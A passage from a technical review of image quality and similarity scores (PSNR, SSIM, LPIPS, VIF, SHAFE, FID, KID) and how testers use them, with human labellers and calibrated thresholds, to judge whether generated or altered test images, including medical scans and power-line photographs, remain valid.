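A similarity score can be too tolerant of rotation. CLIP, which compares what pictures depict, gave Haque and colleagues' photograph a score of 0.93 after a quarter turn. That would be fine for checking that the picture still shows a lake. But if street photographs were rotated and the boxes drawn around pedestrians were not, every box would be in the wrong place, and a tester would need the score to fall.

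### Blur

Blur can erase a fine defect while PSNR stays high. Suppose a crack in smooth porcelain is one pixel wide, 100 pixels long and 30 levels darker than its surroundings. A mild blur replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. The crack becomes three pixels wide and only 10 levels darker than the porcelain. In each row across the crack, one pixel is now off by 20 and two are off by 10, so the squared error is 600. Over the crack's 100 rows, in an image of 65,536 pixels, the MSE is 0.92 and PSNR is 48.5 dB.

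Blurring can raise the score of a damaged picture. If the porcelain image also has the noise from the first calculation, averaging nine pixels cuts the noise variance from 100 to about 11, and PSNR rises from 28.1 dB to 37.3 dB. The crack stands out no better, because its depth falls from 30 levels to 10 while the standard deviation of the noise falls from 10 to 3.3.

Dohmen and colleagues saw this effect when they blurred brain images that already had stripes, noise or mirrored tissue. Most scores improved, especially SSIM. The improved scores were partly justified because the blur made the damage less conspicuous, but the images were no longer sharp enough to be satisfactory.

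*Multi-Marker Similarity enables reduced-reference and interpretable image quality assessment in optical microscopy* (2025) reports the same result for microscope images. SSIM, PSNR and three other scores all rated the most heavily smoothed image well above the noisy one, although the smoothing had removed fine detail that helps people interpret the image. *Next-Acceleration-Scale Prediction for Autoregressive MRI Reconstruction* (2026) likewise shows rival programs that have higher PSNR or SSIM but produce visibly smoother scans. The developers of the program with the sharper scans made that comparison themselves, using selected examples.

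Scores that need no original can have a similar weakness. *RIQE* (2026) describes one for CT and tests it on 18 abdominal images, measuring how much of the signal from a faint 4 mm lesion remained after each noise filter. At one filter strength, the score rated the output of an edge-preserving filter higher than the unfiltered image in all 18 cases, though only 29% of the lesion's signal remained. It never rated ordinary smoothing higher than the unfiltered image, though smoothing kept 70% of the signal at the same strength. The lesion was hard to detect even before filtering, so few readers would have found it in any version, but the score still ranked the filters in the wrong order for this task.

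Wickrema and colleagues conclude that DreamSim matches human judgement better than PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, but they collected no ratings. They altered 24 photographs of buildings in 12 ways at 20 strengths, and a much larger set of everyday photographs in 15 ways at five strengths. On the buildings, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS dropped steeply at the lightest blur and then stayed about level, so they could not separate moderate from severe blur. DreamSim fell steadily, but a steady decline only shows that a score follows the strength setting.

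The amount of fine detail in the image probably explains the difference. Blur changes pixels near edges, and a picture of buildings has edges almost everywhere, while much of a brain scan is smooth tissue or black background. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with retinal photographs in which SSIM reflected blur but PSNR hardly did. Testers should therefore blur a few of their own images and see how far a score falls before relying on it.

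A separate measure of sharpness is easy to add. Dohmen and colleagues tested several that need no reference image, and all but one clearly distinguished weak blur from strong. However, noise adds fine detail, so most of these measures overestimate the sharpness of noisy images. The median score on one measure, Blur Effect, which is higher for blurrier images, was 0.41 for blurred images, 0.21 for noisy images and 0.33 for images with only a change in brightness, which does not affect sharpness. An image that is both blurred and noisy could therefore pass a sharpness check. Noise had less effect on another measure, blurred edge width.

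### Lesions that vanish and lesions that appear

*Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* gives a formula for how much a local error changes the PSNR of a whole scan:

change in PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

f is the share of the image that the lesion occupies, and r is how many times larger the mean squared error is inside the lesion than elsewhere. In the 256-by-256 image with noise of 10, also erasing the mark gives an f of 100 / 65,536 and an r of 6,500 / 100, or 65. PSNR drops from 28.1 to 27.7 dB. Noise therefore makes a missing mark even harder to detect from the score.

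The effect is far smaller in a whole brain. A stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about 6 mm across, occupies less than a ten-thousandth of the brain. If the error inside it were 100 times the error elsewhere, erasing the stroke would change PSNR by only about 0.03 dB. The factor of 100 is an assumption, but even a factor of 1,000 would change PSNR by only about 0.3 dB.

The review also describes a possible real case. In the study of two-minute and ten-minute brain examinations, the neuroradiologists' main diagnoses differed for one patient of 66. A tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was less visible on the fast scan. This was partly because the fast scan used thicker slices, so the software was not necessarily the cause.

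Expert readers have also disagreed with good scores. In *Flexible Multi-Stack Super-Resolution of Clinical Brain MRI Using Hetero-Orientation Variational Encoding* (2026), seven neuroradiologists compared programs that build detailed brain scans from coarser clinical ones, assessing 44 cases without knowing which program had produced each image. One program, SegResNet, was competitive on PSNR and SSIM in several simulated tests, but the readers judged its image quality to be poorer. Its faults were local, such as wedge-shaped artifacts and blurred boundaries between structures. The scores came from simulated data and the readers saw real scans, so the difference in images may explain some of the gap.

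Invented detail is harder to study, because researchers first need images in which they know what is false. When two experts marked invented areas in 50 scans, their agreement was only 0.30 by Cohen's kappa. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, therefore made a diffusion model add false structures to brain scans at known places. They degraded 1,450 sharp MR images to resemble scans from a cheap low-field machine, then had the model restore each one three times. The first restoration had no deliberate errors, the second had false detail that contradicted the degraded scan, and the third had false detail that fitted the degraded scan as well as the first did. Two experts who saw the altered images mixed with ordinary restorations identified them correctly only 50.5% of the time.

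The table shows how often each score rated a randomly chosen image with false detail as worse than a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column uses 300 hand-labelled outputs from three real restoration programs.

| Score | False detail that contradicts the scan | False detail that fits the scan | Real programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
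| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| VIF | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| DISTS | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| SHAFE (ResNet-50) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE (DINOv3) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

At its best cut-off, SSIM missed 99% of the altered images. Multi-scale SSIM did well when the false detail contradicted the scan, but when the false detail was better hidden, it usually rated the altered images as closer to the truth than valid ones.

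In a separate example, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all gave better scores to images with false detail than to correct images with a slight blur. These metrics usually penalise blur too little, but both results have the same cause. The false detail changed a small area a lot, which affected the scores less than the blur's small changes to every edge.

A neural network in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) also invented detail when it rebuilt MR scans from about a third of the measurements. The SSIM of its images was only 0.025 below that of faithful images made from complete measurements. Their PSNR was 2.41 dB lower, which is a 74% larger squared error. But ordinary blur or noise could have caused a drop of that size, so the PSNR difference alone does not show that the network invented detail.

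If the tester knows where the finding should be, the simplest fix is to score only that area. In a box of 20 by 20 pixels around the erased mark, the MSE is 1,600 and PSNR is 16.1 dB, while the noisy picture still scores 28.1 dB, so PSNR now ranks the two images as an inspector would. *Standardized Images and Evaluation Metrics for Tomography* (2026) found the same effect on reconstructed scans, where SSIM was much lower in selected regions than over the whole image.

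A region's SSIM score can depend on pixels outside the region, because windows near its border extend beyond it. In a test of the software described in *QICOM* (2026), changing only pixels outside the region lowered its SSIM from 0.843 to 0.800, even after the program had trimmed the region's edge. The score stayed constant when the program counted only windows that lay completely inside the region. That method cannot score a very small finding, such as a mark of 10 by 10 pixels, because no 11-by-11 window fits inside it.

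Region scores also miss errors outside the region they cover. A tester who scores only the area of a known tumour will not see that the software has added another tumour on the other side of the brain. Outlining tumours separately in both images catches this, and in Dohmen and colleagues' tests the overlap between the outlines fell clearly when mirroring had added or removed a tumour. This requires a reliable outlining program for each kind of finding. The two images must also line up, because a shift alone reduced the overlap to 0.29.

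### Whether deep features solve both problems

LPIPS, which rises as images become less alike, was far higher for noisy brain images (0.44) than for brain images with mirrored tissue (0.04) in Dohmen and colleagues' tests. This is the opposite of what would be expected, since deep features ought to respond to a change in what a picture shows, and Bhatt and Kaiser's result suggests that LPIPS can disregard grain. In Haque and colleagues' comparison, LPIPS was about the same for a noisy copy of a photograph (0.25) as for an unrelated photograph (0.24).

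The difference probably comes from the reference image. Bhatt and Kaiser compared two noisy photographs, whose grain produces similar activations even though the specks differ. The others compared a noisy image with a clean one, as a tester does after adding noise to a photograph. LPIPS also scales the activations at each position to the same length, so in a flat area, where the clean image produces weak activations, even weak grain can account for most of the activation pattern.

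*Deep Analog* (2026), a paper about software that imitates photographic film, reports the same problem with desired film grain. Adding the grain lowered PSNR and worsened LPIPS, while SSIM stayed near 0.923. The paper attributes the LPIPS result to a network that never learned to tell film grain from unwanted noise, and relies on experts to judge the finished pictures.

Deep features are also weak at small structured changes. LPIPS and DISTS performed close to chance on all of Kim and colleagues' artificial errors. *PROVE* (2026), a test of object-removal software, found that some deep scores rate a blurred patch as a clean removal because a uniform patch resembles the background. It traces another failure to a network that suppresses small local differences by summarising the whole image in a single list of numbers.

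Wickrema and colleagues' tests also confirmed DreamSim's bias towards the foreground. When they damaged either the foreground or the background of about 500 photographs, DreamSim's score fell more for foreground damage, while PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS depended mainly on the size of the damaged area.

Kim and colleagues' own score, SHAFE, shows that much of the weakness comes from averaging. It measures a deep-feature distance for each patch, then gives the worst patches far more weight:

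SHAFE = Σ wᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(δᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(δⱼ / τ)

Here δᵢ is the distance for patch i, wᵢ is its weight, and τ controls how strongly the worst patches dominate the score. Suppose 99 patches have a distance of 0.05 and one with a false lesion has 0.80. The plain average is 0.058, barely above the 0.05 of a valid image. With a τ of 0.1, the patch with the false lesion gets about 95% of the weight and the score is 0.76.

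With ResNet-50, a network trained on the same kind of everyday photographs as the one in LPIPS, SHAFE reached 0.82 and 0.72 on the artificial errors, while LPIPS reached 0.51 and 0.50. The two scores differ in other ways, but the weighting is probably the main reason for the gap.

At its best cut-off, the ResNet-50 version of SHAFE still missed 27% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 25% of the sound ones, and Kim and colleagues chose that cut-off using the same images. One misaligned edge or speck of dust could dominate the score just as a false lesion could. SHAFE also smooths both images before comparing them. This reduces the effect of noise, but it would also weaken a hairline crack.

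On the outputs of real programs, the ResNet-50 version reached only 0.58, the same as PSNR. The version built on DINOv3, a newer network, reached 0.79, so the choice of network mattered there as well as the weighting. People labelled those 300 images by hand, and the experts had agreed poorly when marking invented detail, so the 0.79 is uncertain.

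## Setting an acceptance threshold and sending doubtful images to people

Someone must choose an acceptance threshold before a similarity score can be used to filter images. That choice needs human judgements, because the formulas for SSIM and VIF don't specify the score at which an image of a snowy insulator stops being usable. Software engineers have tried two ways of using those judgements. One sets the threshold at the score where people start to make mistakes. The other lets a program decide the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to a person.

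### Where people start to fail

Hu and colleagues wanted to test car-recognition software on altered photographs without counting errors that people would also make. They needed to know how far each kind of alteration could go before people stopped recognising the cars.

The alteration software's settings were a poor measure of how much a picture had changed, because the same setting affects pictures differently. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, but brightening an already bright one by the same amount can wash the car out. The researchers instead measured the effect on the picture using the visual change, 1 − VIF, which runs from 0 (no visual information lost) to 1 (all of it lost). They set the value to 0 when a second score, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, indicated that people could not see the alteration.

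The researchers started with 50 alterations from two software libraries and used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to keep the 45 that could be dangerous in practice. They then tested eight of the 31 that vary smoothly in strength: colour shifts, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and random (Gaussian) noise.

For each alteration, the experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet. About 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk took part, seeing one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds and answering "car" or "not car". Five people judged each picture, which gave 40,000 answers on altered pictures and 40,000 on originals, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The answers on originals are needed for comparison because people make some mistakes at that speed even on unaltered photographs.

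The researchers then grouped the pairs into equal-width intervals of visual change and smoothed the results. They ran a one-sided binomial test in each interval, which gives the probability of getting so few correct answers if the alteration had no effect. The threshold is the visual change at which the drop in correct answers first becomes statistically significant.

Suppose people label about 95% of the original images correctly. If they label 186 of 200 images correctly in some interval of similarity scores, the interval passes, because a result that low would occur by chance about 13% of the time even if their accuracy were still 95%. If they label only 180 correctly, a result that low would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time, so the threshold goes at that interval.

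They also ran the test with a second criterion, whether people gave the altered picture the same answer as the original, right or wrong. The table gives the largest visual change that people tolerated under each criterion.

| Alteration | ImageNet, still correct | ImageNet, same answer | CIFAR-10, still correct | CIFAR-10, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
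| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | not tested | not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |

People still recognised cars in noisy photographs with a VIF of only 0.09, but colour jitter began to mislead them at a VIF of 0.52. A tester who applied the jitter limit to every picture would reject many noisy photographs that people can recognise, while applying the noise limit would let through jittered ones that people can't.

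When people were asked the same question about both collections, the limit on visual change for JPEG compression was 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10. A compressed picture with a visual change of 0.80 would therefore pass on ImageNet and fail on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and already look blurry, so they have less detail to lose.

A threshold therefore applies to one kind of change in one collection of pictures, used for one task. People could recognise a car in a defocused photograph with a VIF of 0.02, but no inspector could find a hairline crack in such a picture.

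Hu and colleagues agree that the thresholds should not be reused for a different kind of picture. To check that the thresholds hold for new pictures of the same kind, they refitted the curves on two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, and found no significant difference from the full data. This check is weaker than it sounds, because each subset is part of the full data and any two such subsets share at least a third of their pictures. The brightness limits in their text (0.80 and 0.86) differ slightly from those in their table.

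The method tends to produce looser thresholds when the study is small. With 20 answers in an interval instead of 200, a fall from 95% to 85% correct would not be statistically significant, so the threshold would move further out. Each threshold also describes the average image in an interval, so some images within the threshold will be unrecognisable and some beyond it will still be recognisable.

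Even so, the limits revealed a problem with ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark that alters photographs at five fixed strengths. Some of its brightness changes go beyond what people tolerated, so some of the failures on it are probably false alarms. Its noise, frost and defocus blur stop short of the limit, so it leaves out harder images that people can still recognize.

### Reusing a threshold for similar changes

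In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for alterations that could share human data, which would reduce the need to collect five thousand answers for each one. Their 7,718 participants saw pictures altered in 14 ways, again for 200 milliseconds, and chose among 16 categories.

People's accuracy fell in much the same way for four kinds of noise, and in much the same way for five kinds of blur. A tester could therefore collect answers for one kind of noise and use the resulting threshold for the other three. Motion blur did not match the other blurs, and brightness, frost and the two colour changes each had their own pattern.

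Shen and colleagues suggest testing whether existing data can be reused for a new alteration by showing people altered pictures and asking whether the same alteration produced them. If people can only guess, the data can probably be reused. The researchers estimate that this test takes about five minutes, compared with more than five hours for the full experiment. It misses alterations that look different but hinder recognition equally.

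Most of the neural networks in the study performed better on one kind of noise than on another that people found equally hard, so a tester who uses the same threshold for both still has to test the software on each.

The approach covers only changes to pixel values, because VIF cannot handle a picture that has shifted or rotated. The power-line company used a generative model to add snow to scenes, and such a model may also move, remove or add objects.

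### Thirteen scores on power-line pictures

SmartInside AI gave Ghobari and colleagues 847 photographs of power equipment in South Korea. The image-editing model InstructPix2Pix added rain, fog and snow to each at three strengths, producing 7,623 altered pictures. The two labellers and the company's experts checked these, and the researchers dropped the pictures on which the labellers disagreed. This left 6,493 pairs, of which 54.2% were valid.

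The second collection has 1,574 pairs from the CIFAR-10 part of the car experiment. A picture counted as valid if most people gave it the same label as its original, and 80.7% were valid.

The researchers computed 13 scores for every pair, including PSNR, SSIM, VIF, several comparisons of pixel values and textures, and the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. Two of the 13, cosine similarity and classifier perceptual loss, were deep-feature scores. Cosine similarity measures how closely a network's activation vectors for the two images point in the same direction. Classifier perceptual loss is a distance, so it should fall as validity rises. The table gives the Pearson correlation of six scores with the valid/invalid label.

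| Score | Power-line pictures | CIFAR-10 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Feature cosine similarity | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| VIF | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Classifier perceptual loss | −0.58 | −0.28 |
| SSIM | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| PSNR | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.02 | −0.09 |

Cosine similarity and VIF follow the experts' judgements well on the power-line images, but on CIFAR-10 cosine similarity is useless and even the best score explains only about 8% of the variation in the labels (0.28 squared). A score picked for its results on the power-line images would have been a poor choice for CIFAR-10.

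Ghobari and colleagues attribute the difference to resolution, since the power-line pictures are 512 by 320 pixels. The labels may matter as much. People had 200 milliseconds for each CIFAR-10 picture, so some "invalid" labels are probably mistakes that no score can predict. The power-line collection also mixes light weather with heavy weather, which can raise a score's correlation with the labels. The published correlations are for the whole collection, so they don't show whether VIF can separate valid from invalid pictures in heavy snow, where a tester would most need it to.

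Among the five best scores in each collection, every pair but one correlated below 0.75, which is a reason to combine several scores. The exception was cosine similarity and VIF on the power-line pictures, which correlated above 0.9, so VIF adds little to cosine similarity there.

### A program for the clear cases, people for the rest

Ghobari and colleagues combine all 13 scores in a classifier and put it in a loop with a human labeller:

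1. People label part of the collection, for example 10%.
2. The program trains a classifier on the scores of the labelled pictures. The most successful type was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote.
3. The classifier predicts a label for each remaining picture and gives its confidence. The program accepts predictions at or above a chosen level, such as 0.95.
4. When no confident predictions are left, the program draws a random batch of the doubtful pictures and asks a person to label them.
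5. The program retrains the classifier on all the labels so far and returns to the third step, until no pictures remain.

The classifier uses only 13 numbers per picture, so it can retrain almost instantly while the person waits. In the last step, however, it trains on all the labels so far, including its own earlier predictions. The program never revisits those predictions, so a confident early mistake stays in the training data.

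The researchers tried 720 combinations of settings on each collection. The two targets SmartInside AI considered worthwhile were 96% accuracy with people labelling at most 40% of the pictures, and 99% with people labelling at most 60%. Only random forests and support vector machines could meet them. After the choice of classifier, the confidence level mattered most, while the size of the batches and the initial sample made little difference.

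They also compared the loop with thresholds on a single score, given the same amount of human labelling. For VIF, they tried every threshold in steps of 0.001 and kept the one that was most accurate on the labelled pictures. Combining the scores raised average accuracy by 4.6% over VIF alone and by 15% over the autoencoder's error alone. The loop raised it by a further 7.5%, largely because people judged the difficult pictures.

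The complete method averaged 96.7% precision and 99.5% recall, so about 3.3% of the images it accepted were invalid, and it rejected 0.5% of the valid ones. The company would lose very few good tests, but its engineers would still investigate some false alarms.

### How often the automatic labels are wrong

Overall accuracy makes the automatic part look better than it is. The researchers simulated the human labeller by looking up the correct label, so every human label counts as right and all the errors are among the automatic ones:

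error among automatic labels = (1 − overall accuracy) / (1 − share labelled by people)

For the power-line pictures at 99% accuracy, this is 0.01 / 0.57, or about 1.8%. The last column of the table shows the result if people labelled a random share of the same size, without using scores, and accepted the rest unseen.

| Collection | Labelled by people | Overall accuracy | Error among automatic labels | Accuracy without scores |
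|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | 19.5% | 96% | 5.0% | 63% |
| Power lines | 43.0% | 99% | 1.8% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 96% | 7.8% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 99% | 5.6% | 97% |

Both collections reach 99%, but about one automatic label in 57 is wrong on the power-line images and one in 18 on CIFAR-10. The scores help a great deal on the power-line images. On CIFAR-10, people still label four images out of five, and the program does only two or three percentage points better than accepting every image unchecked.

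At the 10 seconds per picture that Wang and Wang needed to spot obvious failures, labelling all 6,493 power-line pictures would take about 18 hours, and labelling 43% of them would take about eight. An inspector looking for lost cracks would need longer per picture, so labelling fewer pictures would save more time.

A company should expect somewhat worse results than these. Each row reports the best of 720 combinations, which the researchers could pick out only because they already knew the right answers. Real labellers also make mistakes. If they mislabelled 5% of the pictures they checked, overall accuracy on the power lines would fall from 99% to about 97%, and training the classifier on those mistakes could lower it further. A company's collection would also include pictures like the ones the researchers dropped.

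The 1.8% also averages over every reason for rejecting a picture, and the published results do not separate whiteouts from lost defects. A missing crack barely changes a whole-image score, so the classifier would probably accept such a picture with confidence and never send it to a person. If so, the remaining errors would be concentrated in the pictures that matter most to an inspector.

### Other filters for generated tests

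Many researchers who generate test images already filter or check them with scores. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists similarity to the original image and scores for whole sets of images, such as FID, and notes that manual inspection is also common.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) filters whole settings instead of single images. It predicts how well a classifier performs under several alterations at once, such as blur with extra brightness and zoom, from tests that use only one or two. Four alterations at six levels each, including "none", give 1,296 combinations, some of which ruin the image.

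For each combination, the tool measures or predicts KID, a set-level score that rises as the altered pictures differ more from the originals. A user can then exclude every combination above a chosen KID. In one of the image tasks, combinations with a KID of up to about 0.06 generally produced pictures that looked valid to the researchers. Two combinations with a total severity of 10 had KIDs of 0.043 and 0.088, and only the first looked usable. Some combinations with a total severity of 14 also had a low KID, so a cap on total severity would have discarded good tests.

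The limit of 0.06 rests on the researchers' own inspection of examples, which is weak evidence. They found that some pictures were identifiable while others with the same KID were not, and that near the limit, pictures with a higher KID were sometimes clearer. KID scores all the pictures produced at one setting together, so a limit can be used to reject a bad setting but not to find a bad picture produced at a good one.

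De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, compared 50 ways of altering pictures to test image-search software. They had LLaVA, an AI model that answers questions about images, rate the results for realism on nine criteria. Pictures from GANs were among the least realistic, while simulated weather caused many search failures but still looked fairly realistic. They tried each technique at only one strength, so one that scored badly might do better in a milder form.

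They also measured how far each alteration moved a picture's embedding, the list of numbers the search software uses to represent it. This distance is useful for comparing techniques, but it would make a bad filter. The software fails when an embedding shifts a lot, so a tester who kept only small shifts would throw away the tests most likely to reveal a fault. A filter should therefore use a different network from the one under test.

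Some filters also need to reject images that have changed too little because, as De Silva and colleagues point out, an alteration too weak to change anything produces a trivial test. *Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (2025), a study of generated characters, discards pictures that are too similar to a training image or too unlike the collection. The limit for being too unlike the collection differs between datasets. For some flaws, a person reviews the pictures the software has flagged. This recovers good pictures that were flagged by mistake, but it cannot catch bad ones that the software missed.

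Wang and Wang's annotator first rejected 24 of 856 synthetic insulator images. A program then ranked the remaining 832 by how close their network features were to the average of real photographs with the same damage. They kept the nearest 52, 104 or 156 of each type, so they did not need to choose a threshold. But such a ranking favours typical damage, and a valid image of an unusual crack would probably come near the bottom.

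### Checking the error rate before relying on the program

The 0.95 confidence level in a loop like Ghobari's is the classifier's own estimate, so it does not guarantee that at most 5% of the automatic labels will be wrong. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found the same problem with language models that judge which of two texts is better. The models' stated confidence overestimated how often people would agree with them.

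Their remedy is to set the confidence level using a sample that people have labelled. The program starts with the strictest level and counts how often the model disagreed with people on the cases that met it. From this count it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for luck in the sample. It then lowers the level step by step and stops before the upper limit exceeds the rate the user will tolerate. Because the steps follow a fixed order, trying many levels does not raise the chance that one passes by luck.

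Allowing for chance when setting the threshold matters. Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with people on text summaries, accepting a 10% chance of missing that target. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, their method met the target 90.8% of the time and left about 44% of cases undecided. When they instead set the threshold where the observed error was just under the allowed 10%, GPT-4 met the target in only 47.5% of the splits.

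The tests covered only text, but the calculation uses just the counts of right and wrong answers, so it also works for pictures. The labelled sample has to come from the same source as the pictures the program will decide on. The table shows how many automatically accepted pictures an expert has to check to be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given limit.

| Invalid pictures found in the check | Error below 5% | Error below 2% | Error below 1% |
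|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| One | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| Two | 124 | 313 | 628 |

A program whose true error rate is 1.8%, the figure for the power lines, would make no mistakes in a check of 149 pictures only about 7% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 5% would be much easier.

### A procedure

Suppose a company has 6,000 pictures of power lines with computer-generated snow, and wants its inspectors to look at as few as possible.

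1. Write down what each picture must preserve and decide which mistake does more harm. Here every defect must survive, no new one may appear, and the company accepts that up to 2% of the pictures nobody looks at may break this rule.
2. Separate the pictures by kind of change and by source, and treat each group on its own. Similar kinds of noise can share a group if the task is to recognise ordinary objects. Snow and fog should not share one.
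3. Draw a random sample from the group and have an inspector label each picture beside its original. Include the awkward ones. Put half of the sample aside.
4. Compute several scores with fixed settings, and calculate at least one only on the area around the known defect. The whole-image scores can find whiteouts, and the local score has a better chance of finding a lost crack.
5. With the first half of the sample, choose two cut-offs. The program accepts pictures above the upper one and rejects those below the lower one, and the inspector looks at everything in between. A classifier that combines the scores can do the same with its confidence.
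6. Check the cut-offs on the half that was put aside. If 240 of those pictures fall in the accepted range and one of them is invalid, the error rate is below 2% with 95% confidence. If three are invalid, it could be as high as about 3%, and the company should raise the upper cut-off and check it on a fresh sample.
7. Keep checking a few randomly chosen accepted pictures once the filter is in use. Start again if the generator, the wording of the request, the camera or the purpose changes.

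If half of the pictures fall in the accepted range, the sixth step needs about 480 labelled pictures. Adding the first half of the sample brings the total to about 960, or 16% of the collection. The inspector still has to look at the doubtful pictures. If most of the collection is doubtful, as it was for CIFAR-10, it is better to have people label everything, because the few remaining pictures take little time to check and are the only ones the program could get wrong.

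## Scores for whole sets of synthetic images

Testers rely on set-level scores for images generated without an original, such as chest X-rays made from a text prompt. The most common is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), and its best-known alternative is the kernel inception distance (KID).

### The arithmetic of FID and KID

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID. A program first feeds every image through Inception-v3, a network that learned to name the objects in ImageNet photographs, and records 2,048 activations from just before the network's answer. These are the image's features. For each collection, the program then computes the average of every feature and a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together. An average and a covariance matrix define a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and FID is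 the distance between the two distributions:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages for the real and generated images, S₁ and S₂ are the covariance matrices, the power ½ is a matrix square root, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature averages 5 in the real images and 6 in the generated ones, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, FID is 1 + 1 = 2, where lower is better.

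*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that real features are often skewed or form several clusters. The Gaussian that FID fits to them is therefore only an approximation. Two collections whose features have the same averages and covariances get an FID of 0 even if the features are distributed differently. The paper also argues that a network trained to recognise objects learns to ignore differences in appearance, and so discards information about image quality.

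FID also depends on the number of images, because it requires estimating a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, which has about 2.1 million different entries. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) reports FID for one generator of brain scans at different sample sizes. It averaged 169.5 with 25 images, 112.0 with 100 and 67.3 with 500. A clearly weaker generator scored 173.4 with 500 images, about as bad as the better generator's score with 25.

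KID uses the same features but doesn't fit a Gaussian to them. It computes a similarity for each pair of images, (x·y / 2,048 + 1)³, where x·y is the sum of the products of the two images' matching features. KID is the average similarity among the real images, plus the average among the generated ones, minus twice the average between the two collections. If the generated images resemble the real ones as much as the images within each collection resemble each other, these terms cancel and KID is near 0.

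KID does not systematically rise or fall with the number of images, because its calculation leaves out each image's similarity to itself. A single small sample can still give a misleading score. Nishankar and colleagues found that two scores of the same type as KID varied more than FID between draws of 25 images.

### One bad X-ray in a good collection

A set of synthetic images can have a good FID even if some of them are unusable. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 among real X-rays. If 999 of 1,000 generated X-rays match the real ones on that feature, and one with impossible anatomy lies five standard deviations from the mean, that X-ray adds about 0.00017 to FID. A slight change in brightness that shifted the feature by a tenth of a standard deviation in every X-ray would add 0.01, about 60 times as much.

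A poor FID does not condemn every image either. A thousand copies of one flawless X-ray would score terribly because they have no variety.

Nishankar and colleagues scored single images by their distance from the centre of the real collection. With FID's features, a generated brain scan lay further from the centre than a real one only 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Features from a network trained on radiology images raised this to 81.9%. But the distance only helps to tell generated scans from real ones, and it favours typical cases, as Wang and Wang's ranking of insulator images does.

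### What set-level scores rank well

FID agrees best with people's judgements when the collections differ clearly in overall quality. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) compared a version of FID with about 1.13 million human judgements of photographs with 116 kinds of damage. The Spearman correlation between the score for each kind of damage and viewers' average preference was 0.656. In *HistoFID* (2026), a pathologist ranked versions of tissue images that differed in staining, focus or compression. The ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the distances between the images' features, and in 86% of cases the version the pathologist ranked closest to the original also had the closest features. The pathologist judged similarity, so this doesn't show whether a diagnosis would stay the same.

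Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FID*, tested how well FID follows people's judgements of generated faces. They trained a face generator and saved it at 24 stages at which FID had improved. FID fell from 20.84 at the earliest of these stages to 4.68 at the last. They recruited 21 people and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. The other 20 saw 30 faces from each stage mixed with 720 photographs, each for 350 milliseconds, and judged whether each face was real.

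The faces looked more real to people as FID fell. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional FID point lowered the odds that someone would judge a face real by about 27%. People also took longer to recognise fakes from later stages of training, which suggests they were less sure. This is good evidence that FID can rank versions of one generator, though almost any measure that improves steadily during training would have given the same order.

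The verdicts on individual faces matched FID less closely. Some faces from the best stages looked fake because of badly drawn glasses or odd skin, while some from poorer stages had convincing glasses and passed as real. The observers also disagreed more about the better faces. Nierula and colleagues conclude that FID is reliable for coarse differences but less reliable when realism depends on local details. They identified the effect of glasses by inspecting selected examples, so its size is unknown.

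FID also undervalues some types of generator. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites a study by Stein and colleagues in which FID rated faces from diffusion models lower than people did. The 2026 paper still describes such scores as an essential baseline where large studies with human raters are impractical.

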